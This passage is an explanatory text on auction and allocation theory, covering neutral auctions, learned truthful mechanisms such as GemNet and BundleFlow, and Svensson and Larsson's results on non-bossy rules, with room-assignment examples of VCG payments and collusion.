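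These limits apply to neutral auctions too, and Daskalakis and Weinberg's theorem implies that neutrality does not lower the maximum revenue here. A seller who uses GemNet can make it neutral and anonymous by averaging over the names of bidders and items, which takes only one random draw and one run of GemNet per auction.

The exact methods are still limited. GemNet needs a grid that grows quickly with the number of bidders and items, and Jiang and colleagues have tight bounds only for two items and uniform values. *BundleFlow* (2025) allows a bidder to value a bundle at more or less than the sum of its items' values. It learns exactly truthful menus for a single bidder but leaves a general version for several bidders to future work.

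### Non-bossiness brings back the queue

Payments no longer help much if the rule must also be non-bossy. Svensson and Larsson showed in *Strategy-proof and nonbossy allocation of indivisible goods and money* that a truthful and non-bossy rule for goods and money can distribute the money in only finitely many ways. If the rule is also neutral, it must be a serial dictatorship, as in the case without money, and the distribution of money must be fixed.

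VCG avoids the conflict between neutrality and strategyproofness because it is bossy. Suppose Ana values room 1 at 100 more than room 2, and Ben values it at 60 more. Ana gets room 1 and pays 60. If Ben had reported 80, Ana would have paid 80, while Ben would have received room 2 and paid nothing in either case. With money, even a rule for two agents can be bossy, because one agent can change what the other pays without changing their own outcome.

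A truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule might let Ana choose first and always have her pay Ben 30. The payment compensates Ben for choosing second, but it cannot depend on his preferences. If Ana values room 1 at 10 more than room 2, and Ben values it at 60 more than room 2, Ana still takes room 1.

Svensson and Larsson also show that if the designer replaces neutrality with the condition that nobody ends up worse off than they started, the rule fixes prices in advance and uses top trading cycles to decide who trades. For example, suppose Ana lives in room 2, Ben lives in room 1, and room 1 costs 30 more. They swap only if Ana would pay 30 to move to room 1 and Ben would accept 30 to leave it. This rule is not neutral because the extra 30 is attached to room 1 by name, so exchanging the room names in both reports does not move the higher price to room 2.

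The case for non-bossiness is stronger with payments than without them, because agents can profit from changing each other's outcomes while keeping their own. Under VCG, Ben could agree with Ana to report that he likes both rooms equally. He would still get room 2 and pay nothing, Ana would pay nothing instead of 60, and they could share the 60 she saved.
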